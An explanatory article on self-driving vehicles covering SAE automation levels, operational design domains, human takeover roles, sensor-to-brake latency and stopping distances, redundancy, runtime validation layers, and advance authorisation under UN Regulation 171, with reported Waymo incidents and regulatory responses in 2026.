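# Self-driving vehicles: decisions authorised in advance, safety rules and human takeover

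## What are the parts of a self-driving system, and who can take over from it?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all of its own driving for at least part of a journey, with nobody controlling it or watching over it. This definition follows the glossary of *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report on law reform in Great Britain by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The vehicle chooses its speed, its lane and when to turn, and carries out each choice without anyone approving it. It is allowed to do this because its maker and the authorities set limits on those choices before the trip. A choice within those limits is a pre-authorised decision. In situations the limits do not cover, either a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a stop.

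Engineers now often class self-driving vehicles as physical AI, roughly, software whose outputs move things. The field has no agreed definition, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *Physical AI*, proposes that a system qualifies if it perceives physical conditions, keeps some representation of them and of what its actions will do, acts through a physical interface, and uses feedback to correct itself. A program that correctly explains how to pick up a glass may still be unable to hold one. Physical actions are also harder to reverse than simulated ones, since a developer can restart a simulation from a saved state but can't undo a real collision. Even a correct estimate is useless for steering if it arrives too late.

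Self-driving cars are the usual example of physical AI. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *Physical AI* describes them as "one of the earliest large-scale deployments of physical AI". Whether they are also the most widespread depends on the definition, since the Shanghai definition can also include adaptive traffic signals and industrial plant. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the driverless taxi business in the United States, reports more than half a million paid rides a week.

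### The driving task, its limits and the fallback

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE, an association of vehicle engineers, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The taxonomy is voluntary and describes systems without setting requirements for them. The ISO version has been under revision since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

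The driving task, or "dynamic driving task", covers everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes deciding to travel and choosing a destination, so someone who types an address into an app is not driving.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task on a sustained basis while engaged. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. Systems that steer and keep a distance from the vehicle ahead while a person watches the road are also excluded, because they perform only part of the driving task.

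Nearly every ADS works only within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its maker designed it for. These can include location, speed, weather, time of day and the state of the road. SAE International gives the examples of a vehicle that drives only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a motorway system that requires fair weather, good lane markings and no construction. The limits of an ODD are not always sharp. A system that needs visible lane lines may continue through a short faded stretch by using its map or following the vehicle ahead, and hand over only if the lines stay missing. The ADS itself determines when a change in conditions requires a fallback.

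Fallback is the response when the ADS cannot continue driving because a component has failed or the vehicle is leaving its ODD. Either a person resumes driving, or a person or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this state can range from braking in lane to leaving the carriageway. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, so a system may be fully capable of driving but only sometimes capable of fallback.

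Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) stress in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than society accepts. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its data link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, that response counted as unsafe.

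### Who must act at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (an automated driving system, or ADS, that can drive wherever a human driver could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for takeover, and they differ in who must act when something goes wrong.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed but recognises only some of the events on a road, so the driver must watch all the time and take over when needed, without waiting for a warning. This remains the driver's role even if they neglect it, for example by reading messages.

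At Level 3, the duty falls on the fallback user, the person in the driving seat. This person need not watch the road but must respond to a transition demand, which is the vehicle's request that they resume driving. (SAE's own terms are "fallback-ready user" and "request to intervene".) SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it. After the demand, the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some Level 3 systems can also stop the vehicle themselves when, for instance, the hard shoulder is clear. They remain at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee this everywhere in their ODD.

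SAE International expects the fallback user to react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even if the vehicle gives no alert. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered that view but concluded that the user should have no duty to respond without a transition demand. The difference matters if a tyre bursts while the user is legitimately reading.

At Level 4, the ADS must perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition. It may invite someone in the driving seat to take over, but that person doesn't have to. Systems at Levels 2 and 3 disengage immediately when the user asks, but a Level 4 system may delay disengaging, and its maker may rule out human takeover altogether if that lowers the risk of a crash.

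Each level applies to a feature rather than the whole car, so one car can offer Level 2 on ordinary roads and Level 3 in motorway traffic jams. The level depends on the manufacturer's design and instructions to the user, so a tester cannot determine it by observing the car. Two cars that behave alike on a given road can have different levels because one maker tells the driver to keep watching. The level indicates who is supposed to act. It does not measure how well the system drives or how reliably the person responds.

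### The people who may intervene

The table lists six roles. One person can have several of them at different points in a single trip. For example, the owner of a Level 3 car is a driver on the way to the motorway, a fallback user in a traffic jam, and a driver again at the exit.

| Person | What the person can see | What the person can do | Must this person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | The road, directly and continuously | Steer, brake, switch the system off | Yes, at Level 2, without any prompt |
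| Fallback user | Alerts and obvious faults; the road, after looking up | Resume driving or stop the car | Yes, at Level 3, after a transition demand |
| Remote assistant | Images and data from the car | Give advice, permission or a new path; the ADS keeps driving | No; a Level 4 ADS must be able to stop without help |
| Remote driver | In a distant station, whatever the data link delivers | Steer, brake and accelerate; overrule the ADS | Only where the design relies on one |
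| Passenger | The road, from a seat with no part in the driving | Ask for a stop, which the ADS may delay | No |
| Police or fire crew | The scene outside the car | Signal to the car, block it, contact the company | The car's design cannot assume it |

SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because it covers both remote assistance and remote driving, which are easy to confuse. In remote assistance, a person supplies information and the ADS does all the driving. For example, if a car stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over, an assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car to proceed. The assistant typically uses a mouse and keyboard, for instance to place waypoints for the car to follow. A remote driver typically has a steering wheel and pedals, and needs a connection good enough for continuous control. As SAE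 defines it, the purpose of remote assistance is to let a trip continue. A Level 4 vehicle's safety should not depend on reaching an assistant, and if it cannot reach one, it should come to a stop.

Passengers often notice trouble first but have the least power to respond to it. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade describes riding in a Waymo with his fiancée in May 2026 when it drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He saw the signs, the lights and the police, and he said the car sped up. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles with no passenger to notice trouble, according to state data examined by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

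Police officers and firefighters have no controls either. If an officer tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, the ADS has to detect and interpret the announcement as a change in its surroundings, and the officer is not a remote driver under SAE's definition. The ADS sometimes fails to do this. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that in November 2026 a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol units that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of the car to force it to slow down. California now also lets emergency officials act through the company. Under rules that California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* summarises, firms must answer calls from these officials within 30 seconds, and the officials can send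 an electronic request that obliges a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes.

### One trip, one closed lane

Suppose a car is travelling in the right-hand lane of a busy road. A work crew closed that lane with cones an hour ago, but the car's map still shows it open.

In a Level 2 car, the driver has to notice the cones and steer around them. The system might not slow down or warn the driver.

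In a Level 3 car, the ADS detects the closure, determines that it cannot handle it, and issues a transition demand. It keeps driving for some seconds while the fallback user looks up, takes the wheel and works out where the open lane leads. If the user never responds, the ADS may still be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If it does not, a separate vehicle function can bring the car to a controlled stop in its path, which here could be in live traffic just short of the cones.

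In a Level 4 car, the ADS may find its own way around an obstacle. If it cannot, it contacts a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and supplies a new path for the ADS to follow. If no assistant answers, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition without help.

Brettin and colleagues find a weak point in this last arrangement. In SAE's example, the unannounced roadworks are inside the car's ODD, so the ADS can still handle the situation if remote help fails. In Brettin and colleagues' example, the construction site is outside the ODD, and the operator guides the car through it. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the ADS is in conditions it was not designed for. The car could hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out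 a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

All of these sequences at Levels 3 and 4 begin when the ADS detects the closure. If it does not, it issues no transition demand, calls no assistant and drives on as if the road were open. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026 because its software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in several cases that spring, CBS News reports. On 5 November, after the company had made corrections, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said that the encounters on that road involved no injuries or collisions. At Level 2, a supervising driver who is watching the road can notice a closure that the software misses.

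### What is on the road in late 2026

Driverless taxis are the most visible Level 4 service. Waymo says it operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives a weekly figure of about 50,000 for May 2024. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five cities and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

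These are the company's own numbers, but the California Public Utilities Commission collects a separate count. That count was 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week by Hubbard's calculation, so one state's regulators oversee a large share of the company's business. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Its service on surface streets continues.

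Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller competing services. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Driverless freight is at an earlier stage. Aurora, a Silicon Valley company, has been testing self-driving trucks in Texas since 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). California opened its roads to heavy self-driving vehicles in April 2026, for both testing and commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

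Driving automation in private cars is still usually supervised Level 2, such as the system Tesla has sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Level 3 remains rare, at least in California, where one company has a permit to deploy it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The analysis also lists 36 companies with permits to test with a driver on board and six with permits to test without one.

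## How does a computed decision move the car?

An ADS controls a car through a chain of software and machinery that runs from the sensors to the tyres. The chain is easiest to follow in a modular design, where a separate program handles each step and passes its result to the next.

### From light on a sensor to force at the tyre

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A modular system brakes in these steps:

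1. A camera turns the light from the pedestrian into an image. Lidar measures her distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures her distance and speed with radio waves.
2. Detection software finds her in this data and outputs a labelled box with a position. Localisation software works out where the car itself is.
3. Tracking software matches the box with boxes from earlier moments, which gives her speed and direction.
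4. Prediction software estimates where she could be over the next few seconds.
5. Planning software picks a manoeuvre, in this case braking in lane rather than swerving or carrying on.
6. The planning software then computes a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.
7. The controller compares the trajectory with the car's measured position and speed, and calculates how hard to brake.
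8. The drive-by-wire system, which is the electronic interface to the brakes, steering and motor, sends that value to the computer that runs the brakes. Brake pressure rises, the pads grip the discs, and the tyres push against the road.

The last step is actuation, in which the steering, brakes or motor carry out a command. According to *4C* (Liu, Liu and Shi, 2021), a car can contain up to 80 electronic control units, small computers that each run one part of the vehicle, and the command reaches the right one over a shared internal network called the CAN bus.

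### How often each stage updates and how long it takes

*Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (Liu and Gaudiot, 2021) gives the update rates of a typical Level 4 system. Its cameras deliver 30 images a second, and its lidar and radar 10 readings a second. Tracking, prediction and planning each run 10 times a second, but the vehicle needs a command 100 times a second.

The time between sensor updates is separate from the time needed to process each one. If the pedestrian appears just after the lidar has scanned that part of the street, the lidar won't measure her for up to 100 ms, however fast the software is. *VAP* (2024) gives average processing times for Autoware, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. The table shows those times alongside Liu and Gaudiot's update rates and the brake delays that Liu, Liu and Shi list for five production cars. The figures come from different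 vehicles, so adding them wouldn't give the total delay for any one car.

| Stage | New results per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30 | Up to 33 ms until the next image |
| Lidar and radar | 10 | Up to 100 ms until the next reading |
| Object detection | 30 from cameras, 10 from lidar | 42 ms for cameras, 16 ms for lidar |
| Localisation | 100 from satellite and motion sensors | 35 ms |
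| Tracking and prediction | 10 | Over 100 ms, including detection |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 10 | Up to 100 ms until the next plan |
| Commands to the vehicle | 100 | Up to 10 ms until the next command |
| Brake response | Continuous | 120 to 362 ms |

Moving data between programs can take longer than processing it. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured an average of 522 ms from perception to decision on a full-size Level 4 vehicle running Autoware, of which message passing took 369 ms. Idle time, when a result has arrived but the next program has not yet started its cycle, also adds delay. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) counts idle time separately from communication and computing.

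He and Shi replaced much of the message passing with shared memory, in which each new sensor frame overwrites an old one. Programs that fall behind skip to the latest frame. The average delay fell to 290 ms. They calculate that this shortens the emergency stopping distance from 64 km/h by 4.1 m.

*COLA* (2023) cites an expectation that automated systems react in under 150 ms, compared with 700 to 1,500 ms for human drivers. He and Shi's vehicle missed that target even after their changes. They tested one vehicle running open-source software, so commercial fleets may well be faster.

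None of these reaction times includes the time the brakes take to respond. In Liu, Liu and Shi's list, the NIO ES8 carried out a braking command after 120 ms and the Hongqi H7 after 362 ms. Steering commands took 108 to 136 ms. Once the brakes respond, their force builds up gradually. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuver* (2021) reports an experiment in which a conventional brake system took 0.74 s to go from zero to 135 bar.

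*Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models this build-up with a simple equation:

rate of change of actual deceleration = (commanded deceleration − actual deceleration) / τ

The brakes' time constant, τ, is the time the car takes to reach about 63% of the deceleration the controller commanded. If τ is 0.2 s, the lag adds about 2.6 m to a hard stop from 50 km/h.

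### What delay does to stopping distance

A standard formula gives the distance a car needs to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to slow, and the second is the braking distance. At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 m/s. In a firm stop on a dry road, a is about 7 m/s², so the braking distance is 13.8 m.

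| Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 13.8 m | 17 m |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 35 m |
| 5 s | 69.4 m | 13.8 m | 83 m |

The 1.5 s row matches the slow end of *COLA*'s range for human drivers. A 5 s delay could represent a person who first has to look up and work out what is happening.

The 0.2 s row is optimistic for an automated car, because even the fastest brakes on Liu, Liu and Shi's list would leave only 80 ms for everything from the camera to the command. Adding He and Shi's original 522 ms to the range of brake delays gives a total delay of 0.64 to 0.88 s and a stopping distance of 23 to 26 m. This distance is shorter than the slow human driver's 35 m, but 6 to 9 m longer than the table's best case.

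Doubling the car's speed from 50 to 100 km/h doubles the distance it covers during the delay but quadruples the braking distance, to 55 m. Poor grip lengthens only the braking distance.

### A decision is a stream of short plans

The planning software computes a new trajectory from the latest data ten times a second, and the car follows only the first part of each one before the next replaces it. The software can therefore revise a decision to brake while the car is braking. If the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb, the car eases off the brakes over the next few trajectories, and if she starts to run, it may brake harder.

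A self-driving car's controller uses the effect of each movement to calculate the next one. Engineers call this closed-loop control. If the car slows less than planned because the road runs downhill, the controller increases the braking within hundredths of a second.

The control loop depends on fresh data. Liu and Gaudiot point out that the controller has to issue its next command on time even if perception is late. Until new results arrive, the car is driving without up-to-date information about its surroundings.

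The harm from a late result depends on what the controller does until it arrives. In simulations, delaying the commands themselves makes driving much worse. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a driving score of 76 with a delay of 100 ms, 50 with 500 ms and 11 with 1 second. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a more abrupt change. Simulated cars collided in at most 25% of runs with up to 100 ms of added delay, but in 83 to 100% of runs with 200 ms.

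When perception is slow, a car drives much better if its controller keeps following the last plan and corrects for the car's current position and speed than if it holds the last command. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), a simulated car with a fast control loop of this kind drove about as well after perception slowed down as before. The same network failed at five perception updates a second when the car held its last command between updates.

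*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast and a test of delay on a real car. The car drove a 143 m route with a right turn, at no more than 4 m/s (14 km/h), with a safety driver ready to intervene. The controller updated every 10 ms and tracked the newest available plan. One driving network, LTF, completed all five trips with no added delay, all three with an extra half-second and all three with an extra second. With two extra seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

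These trips were few and at low speed. During a one-second delay, the car would cover 14 m at 50 km/h, compared with 4 m at the speed of these trips. A car that accurately follows an old plan can also stay in its lane but fail to respond to a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the image used for that plan.

Closed loops make testing harder too, because a small steering error changes what the camera sees next. Huang and colleagues retrained LTF on 2,667 samples from the local area, and its plans came closer to recorded human driving. But when the retrained model controlled the car, the car drifted out of its lane on both trips.

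### When a plan can no longer be changed

Software can replace any part of a plan that the car has not yet driven, so the plan does not become final at any single moment. Physical limits restrict how the car can change its motion.

One limit is the machinery's response time. Based on the delays reported by Liu, Liu and Shi, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.7 to 5 m between a braking command and its execution. If the planning software changes its decision during that time, the correction takes just as long to reach the brakes. Releasing the brakes also takes time. The conventional system that needed 0.74 s to build up pressure needed 0.47 s to release it.

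The other limit is the stopping distance. With a total delay of 0.2 s, a car at 50 km/h needs 17 m to stop. If the pedestrian is 15 m away when the ADS first detects her, the car would reach her at about 17 km/h even with full braking. Under a new plan, the car could still brake to lower the impact speed, or steer around her if there is room.

This point depends on the car's speed. At 30 km/h, the same car stops in less than 7 m. Slowing down beside parked cars, before there is any pedestrian to detect, therefore gives the car more ways to respond if one appears. Some formal safety rules use the same arithmetic to set a minimum distance that software can check.

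### Keeping the brakes and steering working after a fault

All of this assumes that the brakes and steering work. In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup if they fail. If the electronics that boost the brakes fail, a hard push on the pedal still slows the car. In most cars, a shaft also connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the driver can still steer by hand. A driverless car has nobody to push the pedal or turn the wheel, so its designers have to build the backup into the car.

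Self-driving cars cope with failed parts mainly by carrying duplicates. A second brake unit can take over if the first loses pressure, and a second motor can turn the wheels if the first stops. A backup computer needs enough sensor data to guide the car to a stop when the main computer fails. The power supply needs a duplicate too, because two brake units on the same cable would both fail if the cable broke. Similarly, two computers running identical programs can make the same mistake at the same time.

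A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state after a fault, as a factory conveyor can by switching off. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance.

A moving car cannot switch off when something fails, because it has to keep steering until it stops. A gentle stop from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 7 seconds and 48 m. The steering and brakes therefore have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, at least until the car reaches a minimal risk condition. The backup does not have to be able to finish the trip. A Level 3 car also needs this ability for as long as the fallback user takes to respond. At Level 2, designers can rely more on the driver.

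A backup is useful only if the system detects the fault. He and Shi's shared-memory design includes sequence numbers to keep data in order, a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that a program is still running, and optional checksums to reveal corrupted data. Programs that read the data can also detect a stalled sensor by comparing the data's timestamp with a deadline. The driving software needs similar feedback from the actuators. Liu, Liu and Shi criticise drive-by-wire systems that carry commands to the vehicle but return too little information for the software to respond when, for example, the car does not move as commanded on ice.

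Duplicating hardware adds to a vehicle's cost. In 2021, Liu, Liu and Shi put the price of a Level 4 vehicle at up to $300,000, with sensors and computing accounting for almost $200,000, and added that reliability might require backup hardware. *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, reports that redundancy and standards such as ISO 26262, which covers failures of electronics in road vehicles, are now influencing the design of physical AI more widely.

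Duplicated hardware protects against broken parts but not against bad decisions, because two working brake systems will both carry out a mistaken command.

### What each software design exposes for checking

To catch a bad decision before the car acts on it, engineers need outputs they can check. A modular system produces a list of objects, a predicted path for each and a planned trajectory, and a separate program can examine any of them. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can use the logs to find out whether the detector missed her or the planning software produced a bad plan. A modular design also makes it easier to evaluate each function separately. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation, argues that developers and regulators should do this as well as evaluate the car's overall behaviour.

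Modular systems become hard to maintain. Liu and Gaudiot describe planning software in which engineers add rules by hand for one unusual case after another, until the software is too large to run on time. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the industry's early approach of relying on many specialised modules becomes unmaintainable at scale.

End-to-end systems replace the separate modules with one neural network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems. Training can adjust the whole network at once, so engineers don't have to specify what each part should pass to the next.

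The drawback is that the network may not produce a list of objects or predictions that anyone can inspect. The checks that remain possible depend on its output. If the network outputs a trajectory, as in Huang and colleagues' road tests, a separate program can test it for collisions before the controller follows it, but that program needs its own information about where the obstacles are. If the network outputs only a steering angle and a brake value, a program can catch an abrupt command but has less information about where the car is heading.

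Vision-language-action models take in camera images, reason in words and produce driving actions. One example is Alpamayo, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that the model writes out its reasoning, then generates a sequence of steering and acceleration values, which software converts into a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a road test in which an earlier version produced readable reasoning as the car stopped for a red light and moved off on green.

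An engineer can read that text after an incident, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only numbers. But the same model produces the text, so a sentence about a red light does not prove that the light caused the car to stop. A program can also test a trajectory against a speed limit much more easily than it can judge whether a written explanation is sound.

Some models are also slow to produce a plan. Huang and colleagues timed driving models on one type of graphics processor. Older and smaller networks took 63 to 85 ms per plan, while vision-language-action models and world models, which predict how a scene will develop, took 0.49 to 4.1 s. These times depend heavily on the hardware and model version. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 ms on a newer NVIDIA processor, while Huang and colleagues measured 959 ms for the later Alpamayo 1.5 on theirs.

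Computation is only part of the delay. In Huang and colleagues' car, DriveVA, one of the newer models, took 1.03 s to compute a plan, but the plan was not ready until 1.50 s after the camera image. DriveVA had the highest benchmark score of all the models they compared but completed none of its five trips on the test route. ReCogDrive had the second-highest score of the models they measured on board and also completed none. It missed the researchers' 1.2 s deadline by only 4 ms, so delay probably does not explain its failures.

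### Adding separate checks to a learned planner

Waymo combines these approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers train end to end but that still outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this model can signal that the car should take another route even if the lane is physically clear. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so this one only provides advisory input to the rest of the system.

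A separate validation layer then checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. This layer is a runtime monitor, a component that compares planned or actual behaviour with limits while the vehicle drives and can override that behaviour. Waymo's layer itself uses AI, including techniques from reinforcement learning, rather than fixed rules alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation.

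Waymo's argument is more credible because the company has more driverless experience than its rivals. As Axios notes, the argument also benefits Waymo, because the safety standards it recommends would be harder for newer competitors to meet. Waymo does not say in either post how often the validation layer rejects a trajectory or how often it approves a bad one.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes a more general version of such a check. The paper is a literature review, not a test of a working system, and its author, Barak Or, heads a company called STATE16. The proposed check can approve an action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer the action to a person. It can work without access to the model's internal workings, but it needs reliable information about the surroundings, which Or argues many checks lack.

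One example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a safety margin of 0.2 m, it needs 0.95 m to stop. Its map shows a clear aisle, but its view is partly blocked, and it can rely on only 0.8 m of free space. A check based only on the map approves the movement, while one that allows for the uncertainty rejects it.

The same weakness could affect a car approaching a closed lane. If the detection software misses the closure, as Waymo's did before the June recall, a trajectory into the closed lane can pass every test in a validation layer that relies on that software's output.

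## Why is the car authorised in advance to decide for itself?

A driverless taxi can brake for a pedestrian without anyone approving that particular stop, because engineers and officials accepted, perhaps a year earlier, a system that brakes for pedestrians on streets of that kind. The stop is a "pre-authorised decision", a descriptive term with no legal force. The term explains why the vehicle may act but does not settle who is liable if the decision turns out badly.

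### Approval, veto and advance limits

People can control a machine's choices by approving each action before it happens, by watching and stopping the actions they object to, or by setting limits beforehand and letting the machine act within them. These methods differ in practice when the person does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or the data link is slow.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Example |
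|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or refuses each action | The action does not happen | A driver confirms a lane change that the car proposes |
| Veto | Watches and intervenes | The action goes ahead | The car announces a lane change, then makes it |
| Advance limits | Approves limits before the trip | The action goes ahead if it is within the limits | A driverless taxi changes lane |

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes similar distinctions for AI in power grids, water supply and other critical infrastructure. A "human in the loop" must give approval before the system can proceed, while a "human on the loop" supervises the system and can override it. A "human in command" sets the goals, the safety limits and the point at which the system must escalate a decision. In a fully automated system, nobody takes part in routine decisions, but the system still works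 within predefined constraints. A driverless car combines the last two modes, since people set its limits and then leave it to drive.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to use several modes, sometimes at the same time. Cars already do this when, for example, the driver has to confirm a lane change but the car adjusts its speed and steering within the lane without confirmation.

### From confirmation to notice in UN Regulation 171

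The rules for supervised Level 2 systems show how a regulator can move from approval to veto. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, such as a lane change or a turn.

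In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands the car to act. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes and the driver accepts. If the driver does not answer, the car must not begin. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives the driver enough notice to react and then acts on its own.

Even after the driver confirms a lane change, UNECE requires the car to check that the target lane is clear, that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists, and that the car can hold a stable position afterwards. The target lane must also be within the conditions the system can handle. The lane change therefore needs both the driver's approval at the time and compliance with limits that the authorities accepted earlier.

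The original version of the regulation, in force since September 2024, left the detailed rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. The participating countries later voted 41 to 0 to delete its references to such manoeuvres because readers might misinterpret them, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A separate set of amendments introduced system-initiated manoeuvres and was also meant to let cars skip some requests for the driver to put their hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). These amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 for the countries applying the regulation, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025).

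A further set of amendments extends system-initiated manoeuvres beyond motorways and similar roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces national delegates' discussion in January 2026. China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety defects in the previous one, which did not answer the question. Norway's representative worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The countries adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

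In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects to the change. Under the new rules, a car may overtake without the driver's confirmation, while the driver remains legally responsible for everything it does. The safeguard is a camera that checks whether the driver is looking ahead, but a driver can look ahead while thinking about something else. UNECE concedes in its introduction to the regulation that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged.

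The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a system of this general kind, after more than a year and a half of testing. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over at once, and sensors check their eyes and whether their hands are available. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

### What people approve, from the road down to the manoeuvre

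Advance limits come in layers, and an action has to satisfy all of them.

The outermost layer sets where and in what conditions the car may drive itself, based on its operational design domain (ODD). This is the easiest layer for an authority to change. When California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, the cars were still authorised to make the same kinds of decision on surface streets.

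Inside it are behaviour rules, which apply wherever the car drives. Regulation 171 contains some simple ones, although it governs supervised cars. If a sign lowers the speed limit below the car's current maximum speed, the car must lower that maximum automatically. The driver cannot set a standing margin above the limit. The manufacturer also declares how much sideways acceleration the car can take while holding its lane, and for passenger cars the declared figure may not exceed 3 m/s². On a bend with a radius of 50 m, that corresponds to about 44 km/h:

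v = √(a·r) = √(3 × 50) ≈ 12.2 m/s

The innermost layer is the individual manoeuvre. People approve in advance the conditions that any lane change must meet, such as a clear target lane and enough room behind, and the driverless car judges whether each lane change meets them. If traffic closes the gap, the car checks again a moment later.

UNECE makes some limits firmer than others. It uses "shall" where it expects a system to comply every time, including in tests. It uses "shall aim to" where circumstances may make compliance impossible, and "shall be designed to" where assessors can judge the design more easily than the result. For example, a car must always stay below the current maximum speed, but it only has to aim to avoid a collision once it detects the risk of one, so an approval covers some behaviour that nobody can guarantee.

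### Applying the limits to each action

People approve the limits months before a trip, but the car has to apply them to a plan it made a fraction of a second ago. In his review of checks on physical AI, Or calls this step runtime action authorisation. He argues that the learned model's confidence should never count as permission, because a model can assign a high probability to a physically unsafe action.

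His proposed check asks whether:

- the action suits the task;
- the estimate of the surroundings is reliable;
- the vehicle can physically carry out the action;
- the action will stay safe over the next few seconds;
- local rules allow it;
- a fallback is available;
- someone could reconstruct the decision later.

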